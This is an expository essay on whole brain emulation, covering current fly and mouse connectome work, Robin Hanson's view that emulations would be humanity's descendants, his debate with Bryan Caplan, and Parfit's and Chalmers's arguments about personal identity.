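# Whole brain emulations as descendants of humanity without genetic lineage

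## What a brain emulation is and what it inherits from a person

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Making one is popularly called mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the best working models reproduce only a few fruit fly behaviors. The idea still interests philosophers and economists because a population of emulations would be a strange kind of successor to humanity. Emulations would exist because humans did and would remember human childhoods, but they would inherit no human DNA. The economist Robin Hanson considers them our descendants. Other writers hold that humanity would have died out and left something else in its place. Much of the dispute is about what an emulation inherits from a person, which depends on how the emulation is made.

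### How one would emulate a brain

Researchers use "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of the brain it models. An emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that it has none.

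Ideally, researchers would start while the person is alive, recording how the neurons fire as the person perceives, decides and moves. They would later match the model to these recordings. After the person dies, they would fix the brain tissue with chemicals, destroy the brain by cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with microscopes. With such methods, the original (the biological person whose brain is scanned) would never be alive at the same time as the emulation.

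The physical trace that holds a memory must survive fixation, because no later step can restore it. *Upload the Human*, a web page by the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, credits the company's co-founder Aurelia Song with the first validated method of brain preservation and with both prizes of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Preserving a brain's structure preserves its memories only if they are stored in that structure, as most neuroscientists expect they broadly are. The details are less settled. E11 Bio (2024), an organisation that develops brain-mapping methods, listed an account of how circuits store individual memories among the things it hoped brain maps would make possible.

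Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. If learning works mainly by changing synapses, most of what a person has learned should be in this map. But electron microscopes reveal little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, or which ion channels a cell has. These molecules help set how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. A map with the right connections but the wrong synapse strengths might conceivably produce a working human mind that was not the original person's. Expansion microscopy may provide some of this missing information, because it keeps molecular labels in place while swelling the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses.

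The third step turns the map into a running simulation. Each type of neuron needs a rule for turning incoming signals into outgoing ones, and these rules range from a simple running sum to equations for individual ion channels. To reproduce the person's memory, the model must start with the original's synaptic strengths and change them with experience as the brain did. An emulation that couldn't change them would keep its old memories but form no new ones, much like a patient with severe amnesia for new events. Character probably also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond, and current models mostly leave these out.

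Last, the model needs a body or virtual surroundings. Light, sound and hormonal signals have to reach the right neurons, and the neurons' output has to become speech or movement. This also makes it possible to compare the emulation's behavior with the original's. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several outputs, including personality. The top level for personality is a complete profile that emerges from the neural dynamics, and the top level on another scale is learning over years. They decline to discuss whether a personality would be preserved. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* acknowledges that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality or consciousness. Without that understanding, it would be hard to say much about preservation, and nobody can say how much detail is enough.

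### The technology in late 2026

The whole sequence has come closest to completion in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from the connectome of an adult female fly. It uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, about the simplest kind that still produces spikes. Each is a single point that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

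The model did surprisingly well. When the researchers made its sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, the motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the particular wiring. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would trigger the feeding movement, and ten did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, four triggered some movement.

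One of the model's failures suggests what a scan can miss. A cell type called Usnea is important for feeding in real flies, but in the model it was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. A follow-up experiment indicated that Usnea may work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model did not include.

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, then walks on and eats. Eon says the brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The body has 87 joints, and brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

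In a real fly, more than a thousand descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. The brain model uses only a handful of them, roughly to steer and set speed. Separate controllers that had learned to imitate the walking of real flies move the legs. The team set the links between neurons and movements by hand, and describes the visual input as "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, plasticity, hormonal change and inner states such as hunger are largely missing.

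Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on emulation, judged that the demonstration fell short of a "functional upload". It argued that a brain model in a loop with a body can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, so researchers also have to check the activity of the model's circuits. This objection rests on the distinction between simulation and emulation, and it seems right. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

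The fly work is good evidence that wiring carries much of what a species does, but it doesn't show whether wiring also carries what an individual has become, which a human emulation would have to inherit. Grooming and feeding are behaviors that practically every fly performs, and Eon itself calls the feeding response stereotyped. The connectome came from one fly, which had presumably learned some things during its life, but no one has tested whether the emulation retained any of them.

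Maps have improved since. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, reconstructed 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, is the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the map's publication in the journal *Cell* that September and called it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map is still incomplete, as only 40.1% of the connections that the software detected have both ends on a proofread neuron.

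*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents a second map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a female fly and is expected to include about 160,000 neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that behaviour is centrally controlled. If something similar holds for people, a scan of the brain alone would leave out part of what makes a person move and react in their own way.

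Modellers began using the new maps within months. *FPGAFly* (2026) put a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip, so computing power is hardly the obstacle at this scale any more. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) produced behaviour from the female's wiring without training the network. *The cyborg fly* (late November 2026) found that reflexes still work with engineered actuators but coordination needs stand-ins.

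Mammals are much further off. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest mammalian reconstruction, which covers about one cubic millimetre and contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Only a subset of the neurons has been proofread. The reconstruction is especially useful for emulation because the researchers had first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same piece of cortex while the mouse was awake and watching videos, so the data on structure and activity come from the same animal. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, and The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping one with current methods would take decades or centuries. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 0.00007% of the brain and report that 104 of its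 neurons have been fully proofread.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Images of it at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost around $100 per neuron, and at that price a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to roughly $100 billion.

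Money alone would not make a human emulation possible. By 2025, no team had recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution, and physical limits may prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer from dead tissue how each neuron had behaved in life, which nobody can yet do reliably. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and one of a primate brain in ten. But such models omit fine detail, which is probably where an individual's memories are stored.

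### Genetic, causal and psychological descent

Eon Systems (2026) says that a successful upload should feel like you and have your values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions. Such an emulation would inherit all of these from a person, but not DNA. Whether that makes it a descendant depends on the kind of descent meant.

In genetic descent, DNA passes from parent to offspring. Causal descent is much broader, and holds whenever one thing causes a later thing to exist and to resemble it, whether DNA or something else carries the resemblance. A child descends causally from its parents, and a scribe's copy from the manuscript it was copied from.

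Psychological descent passes on memory, intention and character. Philosophers who follow Derek Parfit distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, and it can hold between earlier and later stages that share few direct links. A woman of eighty may recall almost nothing of being eight, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being twenty-five, and so on back. With emulations, the chain can fork when one is duplicated. The copy begins with all of that emulation's memories and then has experiences of its own. All the emulations that derive from one original make up a clan, and every member could trace the chain back to the same childhood.

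| | Genetic descent | Causal descent | Psychological descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Yes, about half the DNA from each parent | Yes | No, apart from what upbringing passes on |
| Clone grown from a cell | Yes, nearly all the DNA from one person | Yes | No |
| Emulation | No | Yes | Yes, as far as the scan and the model capture it |

Genes alone carry little of a person. A clone would resemble the donor about as much as an identical twin does, and perhaps share a temperament, but it would start life with none of the donor's memories and would not be bound by the donor's promises. An emulation would inherit the original's memories and promises, but not the genes. The original's DNA helped build the brain that was scanned, but the emulation would not use it to run, even if the genome were stored on the same computer.

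The inheritance of memory and character, in the last cell of the table, is a matter of degree and for now only a hope. A scan that captured a brain's general structure but lost its synaptic strengths might produce a being related to the original roughly as a clone is, but without the shared genes. The cell also leaves open whether the emulation would be conscious, since we can look for memory and character in this sense in what it thinks and does.

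Emulations would descend from humans causally and psychologically but not genetically. Having two of the three kinds of descent doesn't settle whether they continue humanity, because causal descent is easy to have. A plaster death mask has it, and no one thinks that a family survives in its death masks. Genetic and psychological descent are both forms of causal descent and differ in what they carry, so the comparison that matters is between those two. Until now, humanity has lasted by passing on genes, while each person's memories have died with them except for what language and teaching preserved. A population of emulations would keep the memories and lose the genes, which leaves open whether humanity would have continued.

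## Hanson's view that emulations are our descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, counts emulations among our descendants. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap to make, and applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out in unusual detail what their society would be like. He doesn't claim much certainty about his conclusions. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, quotes him as expecting the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether or not they do.

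### The world of *The Age of Em*

In Hanson's scenario, the em era begins sometime in the next century or so, once computers, brain scanners and models of brain cells are all good enough. He assumes that other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human ability by then, so ems are the first machines that can do most human jobs. This assumption looks much weaker now that AI systems do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. That affects whether the scenario will happen, but has little bearing on whose descendants the ems would be.

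An employer in this world can train one em and then copy it a million times. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of hardware costs once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about as many useful tweaks to their minds. Employers want copies of whoever does a job best, so copies of a few people do most of the work. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". Hanson sometimes gives a lower number, as in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, where he told Klein (2016) that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

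Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month and the em population to grow with it into the trillions. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes single clans with billions, perhaps even trillions, of members. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human and so lives through nearly three years in a day. The whole era lasts a year or two by the calendar, which is millennia for the ems. Hanson doesn't try to say what comes after it.

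Most ems experience very little of this. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work. These copies start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, often after an hour-long task. An em who makes a spur would see the spur's ending as a stretch of its own life it had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Ems who last longer have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. By then their minds have grown inflexible and younger ems do the work better, so they retire to a slower speed that costs less to run.

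Biological humans also retire, all at once, because they can no longer earn wages. But they start out owning everything that the em economy grows from, and they live on their investments at some distance from the hot, crowded em cities. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the amount they own grows very fast. Hanson thinks ems feel grateful to them but don't respect them.

Becoming an original would be dangerous because the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, but demand would soon shift to the young, who can adapt better to the new world. In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson imagined companies asking the parents of very promising children for permission to scan the children destructively, to give them a chance of success as emulations. Those parents would have a practical reason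 to ask whether the emulation was still their child.

### Who would have descendants among the emulations

If a thousand of about eight billion people are originals, that is one person in eight million. If a trillion emulations exist at one time, each original has a billion of them on average. With 300 originals, the chance of being one drops to about one in 27 million, and the average clan has more than three billion members. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he was already too old to have a chance of starting a successful clan.

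A billion emulations would form fewer than a billion family lines, because most members of a clan would be spurs, who leave behind only finished work. An original's line would depend on the much smaller number of emulations that someone keeps copying.

The family tree of emulations would also have an odd shape. A human's ancestors double with each generation back, until the same people start to appear more than once. Because these lines keep joining, a person with a handful of grandchildren can, many centuries later, be an ancestor of nearly everyone in a country. Each emulation comes from only one earlier emulation, and so on back to a single original, so the lines fork but never join. Anyone who is not scanned cannot join the tree later by marrying into a clan, because the next copy would not mix the two families.

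A larger share of the medieval dead than of people now living would have emulations as descendants. Thirty generations back, each of us has about a billion places in the family tree, more than the number of people then alive. A thousand originals from different parts of the world would therefore descend from a large share of the medieval people whose lines have lasted. Many births and one scan would connect those people to the emulations. Among the living, the originals and their parents and grandparents would total at most 7,000 people, or about one in 1.1 million.

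Everyone else would have a weaker form of descent. They could still have biological children, but the em era would end before a child conceived at its start turned two, so their lines would depend on what happened to biological humans afterwards. They might also have influenced the originals. An emulation that speaks Portuguese, or works the way an old teacher taught it to, has inherited something from people who were never scanned. This inheritance is real but very diffuse, and it reaches the emulations only through what the thousand originals happened to learn.

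Descent can also be collective. If a storm carries a few dozen finches to an island, the island's later finches descend from the mainland species, although almost no mainland finch has a descendant among them. Humanity could have emulated descendants in the same way. This sense fits "our descendants" well enough, but it fits "your descendants" much less well. In *Introduction*, Hanson warns the reader that "your descendants" will probably have habits as different from yours as yours are from your ancestors', and for nearly every reader that "your" can only be collective or cultural.

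The numbers also weaken a comparison that Hanson made to Fitch. He said that two hundred years ago, a farmer who thought of his children as farmers by nature would have seen industry as a threat to them, while a farmer with a looser idea of his family could send them to the city to become industrialists. Hanson said we have the same choice, and that if we're willing to count ems among our descendants, we will want our children to try to become ems. But the cities took in farmers' children by the million, and the big clans would take in about one person in eight million. Hanson compares ems to Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. Parents can hope for that kind of success, but few would base their idea of having descendants on it.

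### What Hanson means by a descendant

Hanson can treat cultural influence as a form of descent because he defines "descendant" very broadly. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defends his claim that AI systems are our descendants too, but the definition covers emulations at least as well. Critics had said he was stretching a biological word into a metaphor. He replies that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, and that evolution by DNA is a special case of it.

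The theory requires only that some things tend to cause later things that resemble them and share this tendency. Selection then favors the tendency, and it spreads. Hanson calls the later things descendants, however the resemblance is passed on. He thinks culture has driven human evolution more than DNA has for many hundreds of thousands of years, so a person whose behavior others pick up already has descendants with no genetic tie to that person.

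A thing can succeed under this kind of selection by lasting, by making existing things more like itself, or by making new things. Hanson considers the last of these the most important. We usually speak of survival and reproduction as separate, but an emulation would blur them, because it would wake up remembering the original's life as its own and would then multiply. The same blurring appears outside Hanson's work. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a dinner in Silicon Valley at which, by one guest's account, the host told the guests they were the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead.

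This definition of descendants is broad. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, Hanson accepts that the moving pebbles are technically your descendants, but not very valuable ones, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts somewhat longer, and a computer virus that could alter its own copies might start an even longer line of descendants. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead other people to write similar novels, so both the later books and their writers count as descendants, though novels depend on humans to reproduce far more than humans depend on novels.

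So the definition is too broad if it is meant to pick out what we would normally call descendants. Oddly, it includes the pebbles but excludes the plaster death mask, which resembles a person but doesn't tend to produce more masks. One reader commented on the post that few evolutionary biologists would accept this usage, because in their field a descendant is biological offspring. That may be true, but the objection is to the word, which Hanson could give up without losing much. He doesn't expect anyone to cherish everything the definition covers, such as pebbles. He writes that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in a broad range of circumstances.

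A more serious difficulty is that a person belongs to several lines of inheritance at once. Hanson (2023), in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants because they are strange. According to On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), this confuses genes with "memes", the ideas and habits people pick up from one another. Each line has its own generations, and what is good for one may be bad for another. On Memetics adds that, on Hanson's usage, even the gut bacteria a person excretes would be descendants. It is reasonable to ask which line someone's descendants belong to, though the bacteria are a poor example, since they come from other bacteria and owe little of their character to the person. An original who never had children would continue in memory and character while their genetic line ended. A relative who regretted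 this would be favoring one line of inheritance over another, which is not a mistake about evolution.

It also isn't clear why we should care about whatever the definition picks out. Another objection under Hanson's post was that instinct and tradition have taught many of us to care about biological descendants, and that using the same word for something else doesn't transfer the feeling. This seems right, because selection explains why people have certain feelings without giving them a reason to act on them. Selection would favor a man who had hundreds of biological children by donating sperm as often as clinics allowed, but hardly anyone thinks a man who doesn't donate is making a mistake. Shared genes don't by themselves seem to be a better reason to care, since parents love adopted children and few people feel much for a fourth cousin.

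Hanson's list of what makes a descendant worth indulging comes closer to what people care about. The first item on it would give an original good reason to favor their own clan, whose members would share more with them than a child does. Someone with no clan would still share a language, some culture and whatever is common to human minds with the emulations. That is a lot, and it may be enough, but a biological grandchild would share all of that and genes too. Emulations would need help mainly at the beginning, before they outproduced everyone else. Apart from the spurs, they would reproduce very well. Much of Hanson's 2016 argument with Bryan Caplan was about whether emulations would harm our other, biological descendants.

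### Studying descendants before disowning them

Hanson expects many of his readers to accept that emulations are descendants and still want nothing to do with them, since emulations would work most of the time for wages that barely keep them running, and would reject many of the values that people hold today. In *On Disowning Descendants*, he compares these readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child for, say, refusing to fight in a war or going to work for a cigarette company. Hanson grants that a child can betray a parent's values badly enough to justify this. But he thinks the parents should first study the child's life and opinions in some detail, and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of the parents' core values or only an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper.

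He applies this to whole eras. Foragers who lived alongside farmers often despised the farmers' way of life, and farmers have often despised industry. If they had asked us, we would have told them to look closely at their descendants before rejecting them. Hanson likewise asks us to find out what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of our era. If we still want to disown them after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." He makes much the same request at the end of *The Age of Em*.

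This is good advice for anyone who would otherwise judge from a headline, but the ems' own view of their lives would be weak evidence, because employers would have copied only the people who took to that life. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, even if they are happy because somebody selected them for it. He objects anyway, saying that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his and he wants to defend them. He is also impatient with people who approve of all future values in advance, because they tend to imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. Hanson does not really disagree, since he allows that rejecting the em era may be true to a reader's core values.

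However, a disowned son is still his parents' son. Hanson's essay is about how to treat descendants whose values we dislike. He assumes that emulations are descendants, so the essay has little to offer a reader who denies it.

### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, denied that emulations are our descendants. Hanson recalls in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan's main concern with an early draft of the book was that it had too little about humans, because Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. In June 2016 Caplan published ten criticisms of the finished version, the first of them about descent. Hanson had told readers who saw no point in envisioning the lives of their descendants that they should quit, because he had little else to offer. Caplan replied that to him, and he believed to almost everyone else, "my 'descendants' are the biological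 humans." He thought Hanson had only pretended to stay out of the philosophy of mind, and that an author who was truly neutral about whether ems are people would have given half the book to the lives of biological humans in the em era.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson took this as a complaint about language and emphasis. He replied that avoiding the usual words for people would have been awkward because he was applying the human sciences to ems. He explained the missing half of the book, on biological humans, by saying that very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan (2016) called this explanation bizarre because, by Hanson's own account, biological humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. That raises the questions of how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

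Hanson has a point that very few children would be born in a year or two. But someone who considers the biological humans their descendants would want to know above all about those children and the world they would grow up in.

To bring out their disagreement, Caplan (2016) asked Hanson on 13 June to rate three scenarios from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: Earth as it currently exists, the Age of Em as Hanson describes it, and the Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within one objective year. Hanson protested that he had written as an expert on facts and that his values should not affect anyone's opinion of the book. He answered anyway, but took 0 and 10 as the worst and best cases and assumed that Caplan wanted the value of the entire future. He therefore treated the first scenario as a future in which humans continue without any AI until they go extinct naturally, and gave it a 2.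 He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage, and so having decent chances of continuing further, and a 4.9 to the same scenario if biological humans went extinct a year later.

Caplan (2016) published the answers the next day and wrote that they were what he had expected and feared. He said that robots wiping out mankind would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it, though he wasn't even slightly worried about this happening. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

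Hanson replied twice in the comments on 15 June. In the first reply he said that Caplan's horror would make sense only to people who thought a creature needed many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of the weight of a human body) to be conscious or to matter morally. He called this view a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". In the second he denied that he was indifferent to human extinction. He thinks the total value of the future is huge, so a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

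The second reply is correct that a tenth of a point could be an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Caplan was complaining about its relative size. On Hanson's scores, reaching the em stage adds three points, and losing every biological human subtracts a thirtieth of that. Hanson would also prefer an em era in which all biological humans soon die, at 4.9, to a long human future without AI, at 2.

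The 4.9 gives biological humans, if anything, a generous weight. If value were simply the amount of experience, and the em era were a fair guide to the whole future, losing biological humans would reduce a 5 only to about 4.99996, because a trillion ems at a thousand times human speed would have about 125,000 times as much experience as eight billion humans. Hanson may only have been rounding, or he may give biological humans more weight than their share of total experience.

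These scores can't establish that ems are our descendants. Hanson gives the em stage a 5 largely because it improves the chances of continuing further, which leaves open whether those who continue would be our descendants. The first reply, about protons, is closer to the disagreement but misdescribes it. Caplan doubted that a simulation would be conscious. He had said nothing about atoms, and a person can share his doubt without caring which atoms a mind is made of.

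Caplan also conceded in his rejoinder that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans "makes sense if ems are literally conscious. Otherwise, not." In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a shorter assessment, he again asked why mere simulations would be conscious. If they aren't, his verdict that ems are no consolation at all follows easily, since no number of unconscious machines could make up for the loss of humanity. If they are, he would need another reason for that verdict, such as a special loyalty to biological humans, and he didn't give one. So the two economists appear to disagree more about consciousness than about descent.

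In the comments, a reader called Jared asked them how terrible it would be, on Caplan's scale, if everyone in the world woke up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally the same as before, and robot bodies cost next to nothing. Nobody is left out in this case, so the problem of the one in eight million disappears. Anyone who still finds it terrible must either object to the loss of biology itself or doubt that anyone has woken up.

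The argument soon moved from values to forecasts. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked how accurate the book was by academic standards, and on 16 June Caplan placed it at the 20th percentile. Caplan also returned to the standing of ems. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, he argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and ems would begin as slaves. Hanson pointed out that the first scans would be destructive, so either the first people scanned would regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. This is a good argument about how volunteers would see ems, since they would hardly give up their brains to become something they thought of as a tool, but it is much weaker evidence of how everyone else, including judges, would see them.

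### Would emulations expropriate biological humans?

Hanson called it "a reasonable hope" that biological humans would become the retirees of the new world. He argued that we don't kill today's retirees and take their property partly because doing so would endanger legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and partly because we have many direct ties to them. Ems might hold back for the same reasons. In his tenth criticism, Caplan replied that ems experience millennia in a single human year, so even a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity per em generation would mean a chance of around 40% per human year.

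If the risk is the same in every generation and independent of what came before, the chance that expropriation has happened after *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 40% after about 100 generations. At the typical speed of 1,000 times human, one human year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives a risk of about 18%. For 100 generations to fit into one human year, each would have to last only ten subjective years, or ems would have to run at about 2,500 times human speed.

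A generation of ems is also hard to define, since ems can multiply without growing up first. One could use the subjective century that Hanson allows for a useful career, which lowers the risk considerably further.

| Length of a generation, in subjective years | Generations in one human year | Risk after one human year | Risk after two human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
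| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan's figure is therefore about twice as high as it should be on the most natural reading, though an 18% chance of losing everything within a year would still be dreadful. He went further in his rejoinder, saying his argument implied that biological humans were "likely to be wiped out" one year into the era. But even his own 40% is too low to call likely, and taking people's property is different from killing them.

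The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on treating the risk in each generation as independent. If safety depends mostly on whether humans and ems set up shared institutions at the start, the risks are closely linked, and getting through the first ten generations would be a good sign for the next thirty. Caplan argues instead, in his shorter assessment, that the danger would rise with time, as ems developed their own identity and social network while biological humans held most of the wealth and contributed nothing to the economy.

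Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He answered that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two. Caplan meant to show what would follow if ems were as human as Hanson says they are, not to make a forecast. He thinks employers would select ems for docility and that the ems would pose no serious threat.

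On Hanson's view, emulations have a stronger claim to be our descendants the more they take after us, but that resemblance also gives us more reason to fear from them what people have always had to fear from one another. Hanson's hope rests partly on personal ties between emulations and humans. Inherited memory would supply some of these, since many emulations would remember a human childhood, but they would remember the families of only about a thousand originals. Most biological humans would be strangers to them and would have to rely on the law for protection.

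## The view that humanity continues wherever human minds do

Jared asked Hanson and Caplan to imagine everyone waking up inside a computer with the same minds as before. Anyone who thinks a person is basically a mind would readily conclude that everyone is still there, so humanity has survived. The arguments for this view are about individual persons, and extending them to humanity as a whole requires a further step.

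### Dividing a person

The best-known of these arguments comes from Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971). Parfit argued that the question "Will I still exist?" need not have a true yes-or-no answer, and that we can settle important questions about survival and responsibility without one. Most of us assume otherwise, though nobody makes the same assumptions about nations. A historian can know everything about the Norman Conquest and accept that nothing settles whether England was the same nation after 1066.

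Parfit used a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. A surgeon divides Parfit's brain and puts each half into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would presumably survive if one half were transplanted successfully and the other half died. But then, he asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He can't have become just one of the two, because there is no reason to pick one over the other. Saying that he is both doesn't help much either. They could live at opposite ends of the earth, and if one killed the other in a duel, we would have no sensible way to count the survivors.

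Derek Parfit's solution was to stop asking which of the two resulting people is the original. Identity is a one-to-one relation, so the original person can't be identical with both, but each is related to him exactly as a lone survivor would have been. Parfit thought that regarding division as death would be like hearing of a drug that doubles your years of life and regarding taking it as death, the only difference being that with division the extra years run side by side.

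On this view, what matters in survival is mostly psychological connectedness and continuity. An obvious objection is that people can remember only their own experiences, so an account that rests on memory already assumes identity. Parfit avoided this by adopting Sydney Shoemaker's wider notion of "q-memory". Someone q-remembers an experience if they have a belief about it that seems like a memory, somebody did have the experience, and the belief depends on the experience in the way that memories normally do. An emulation that recognized a tune could say that it q-remembered hearing it, without settling who had heard it.

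Parfit then imagined beings who reproduce by dividing, as amoebas do, but are otherwise like us. When one of them, A, divides, each of the two resulting beings is as close to A as Parfit today is to Parfit tomorrow. As they continue to divide, memories fade, plans succeed or lapse, and characters drift. After four divisions, A may have no direct psychological link to any of the sixteen resulting beings, and would be about as distant from them as Parfit from his great-great-grandson. He suggested that A call anyone who descends from A a "descendant self", which implies only continuity, and use "future self" for those to whom A has direct connections. The matching terms for earlier beings are "ancestral self" and "past self". A descendant self of A's descendant self is always A's descendant self too, but being A's future self is a matter of degree and can cease after enough divisions.

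Hanson's clans would form a tree of this shape, because their lines fork but never join. Parfit also considered beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. For them, "ancestral self" would cover too many people to be useful, because everyone alive before one date might be an ancestral self of everyone alive after another.

However, each survivor of division has half of the original living brain, while an emulation has none of it. Someone could accept everything Parfit said about division and still think that what matters in survival requires some of the original brain. Parfit's *On "The importance of self-identity"* (1971) goes further and concludes that a kind of "resurrection" without bodily continuity should be considered as good as survival. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, applies a similar idea to a dying crash victim who must choose between a dangerous brain transplant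 and a scan that would let a supercomputer run a new body. Taveira recommends the scan, on the grounds that functional and psychological continuity make up personal identity. A successful transplant would preserve these too, so the preference for the scan seems to depend on the danger of the transplant.

### Chalmers on surviving an upload

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies these questions to emulation. He distinguishes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians slice the brain and build a model from the slices. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time, learn to do what each neuron does, and replace it. Nondestructive uploading would use a scanner fine enough to record every synapse from outside the brain, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. He presents one argument that the person survives and one that the person doesn't. Both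 assume that an emulation can be conscious, which is disputed.

The argument against survival starts from the nondestructive case. Yesterday someone uploaded Dave without harming him, so today there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and most people would say that he also keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. The argument then runs as follows:

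1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because destroying a brain in one room does nothing to a computer in another. Some philosophers would still reject it. On a "closest-continuer" theory, a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave could be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on facts that have nothing to do with DigiDave. Rejecting the first premise is awkward too. If DigiDave is Dave, then so is BioDave, who is at least as good a candidate, and the two would be identical to each other even while thinking different thoughts. Chalmers thinks the best reply is Parfit's view that Dave survives as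 both without being identical to either.

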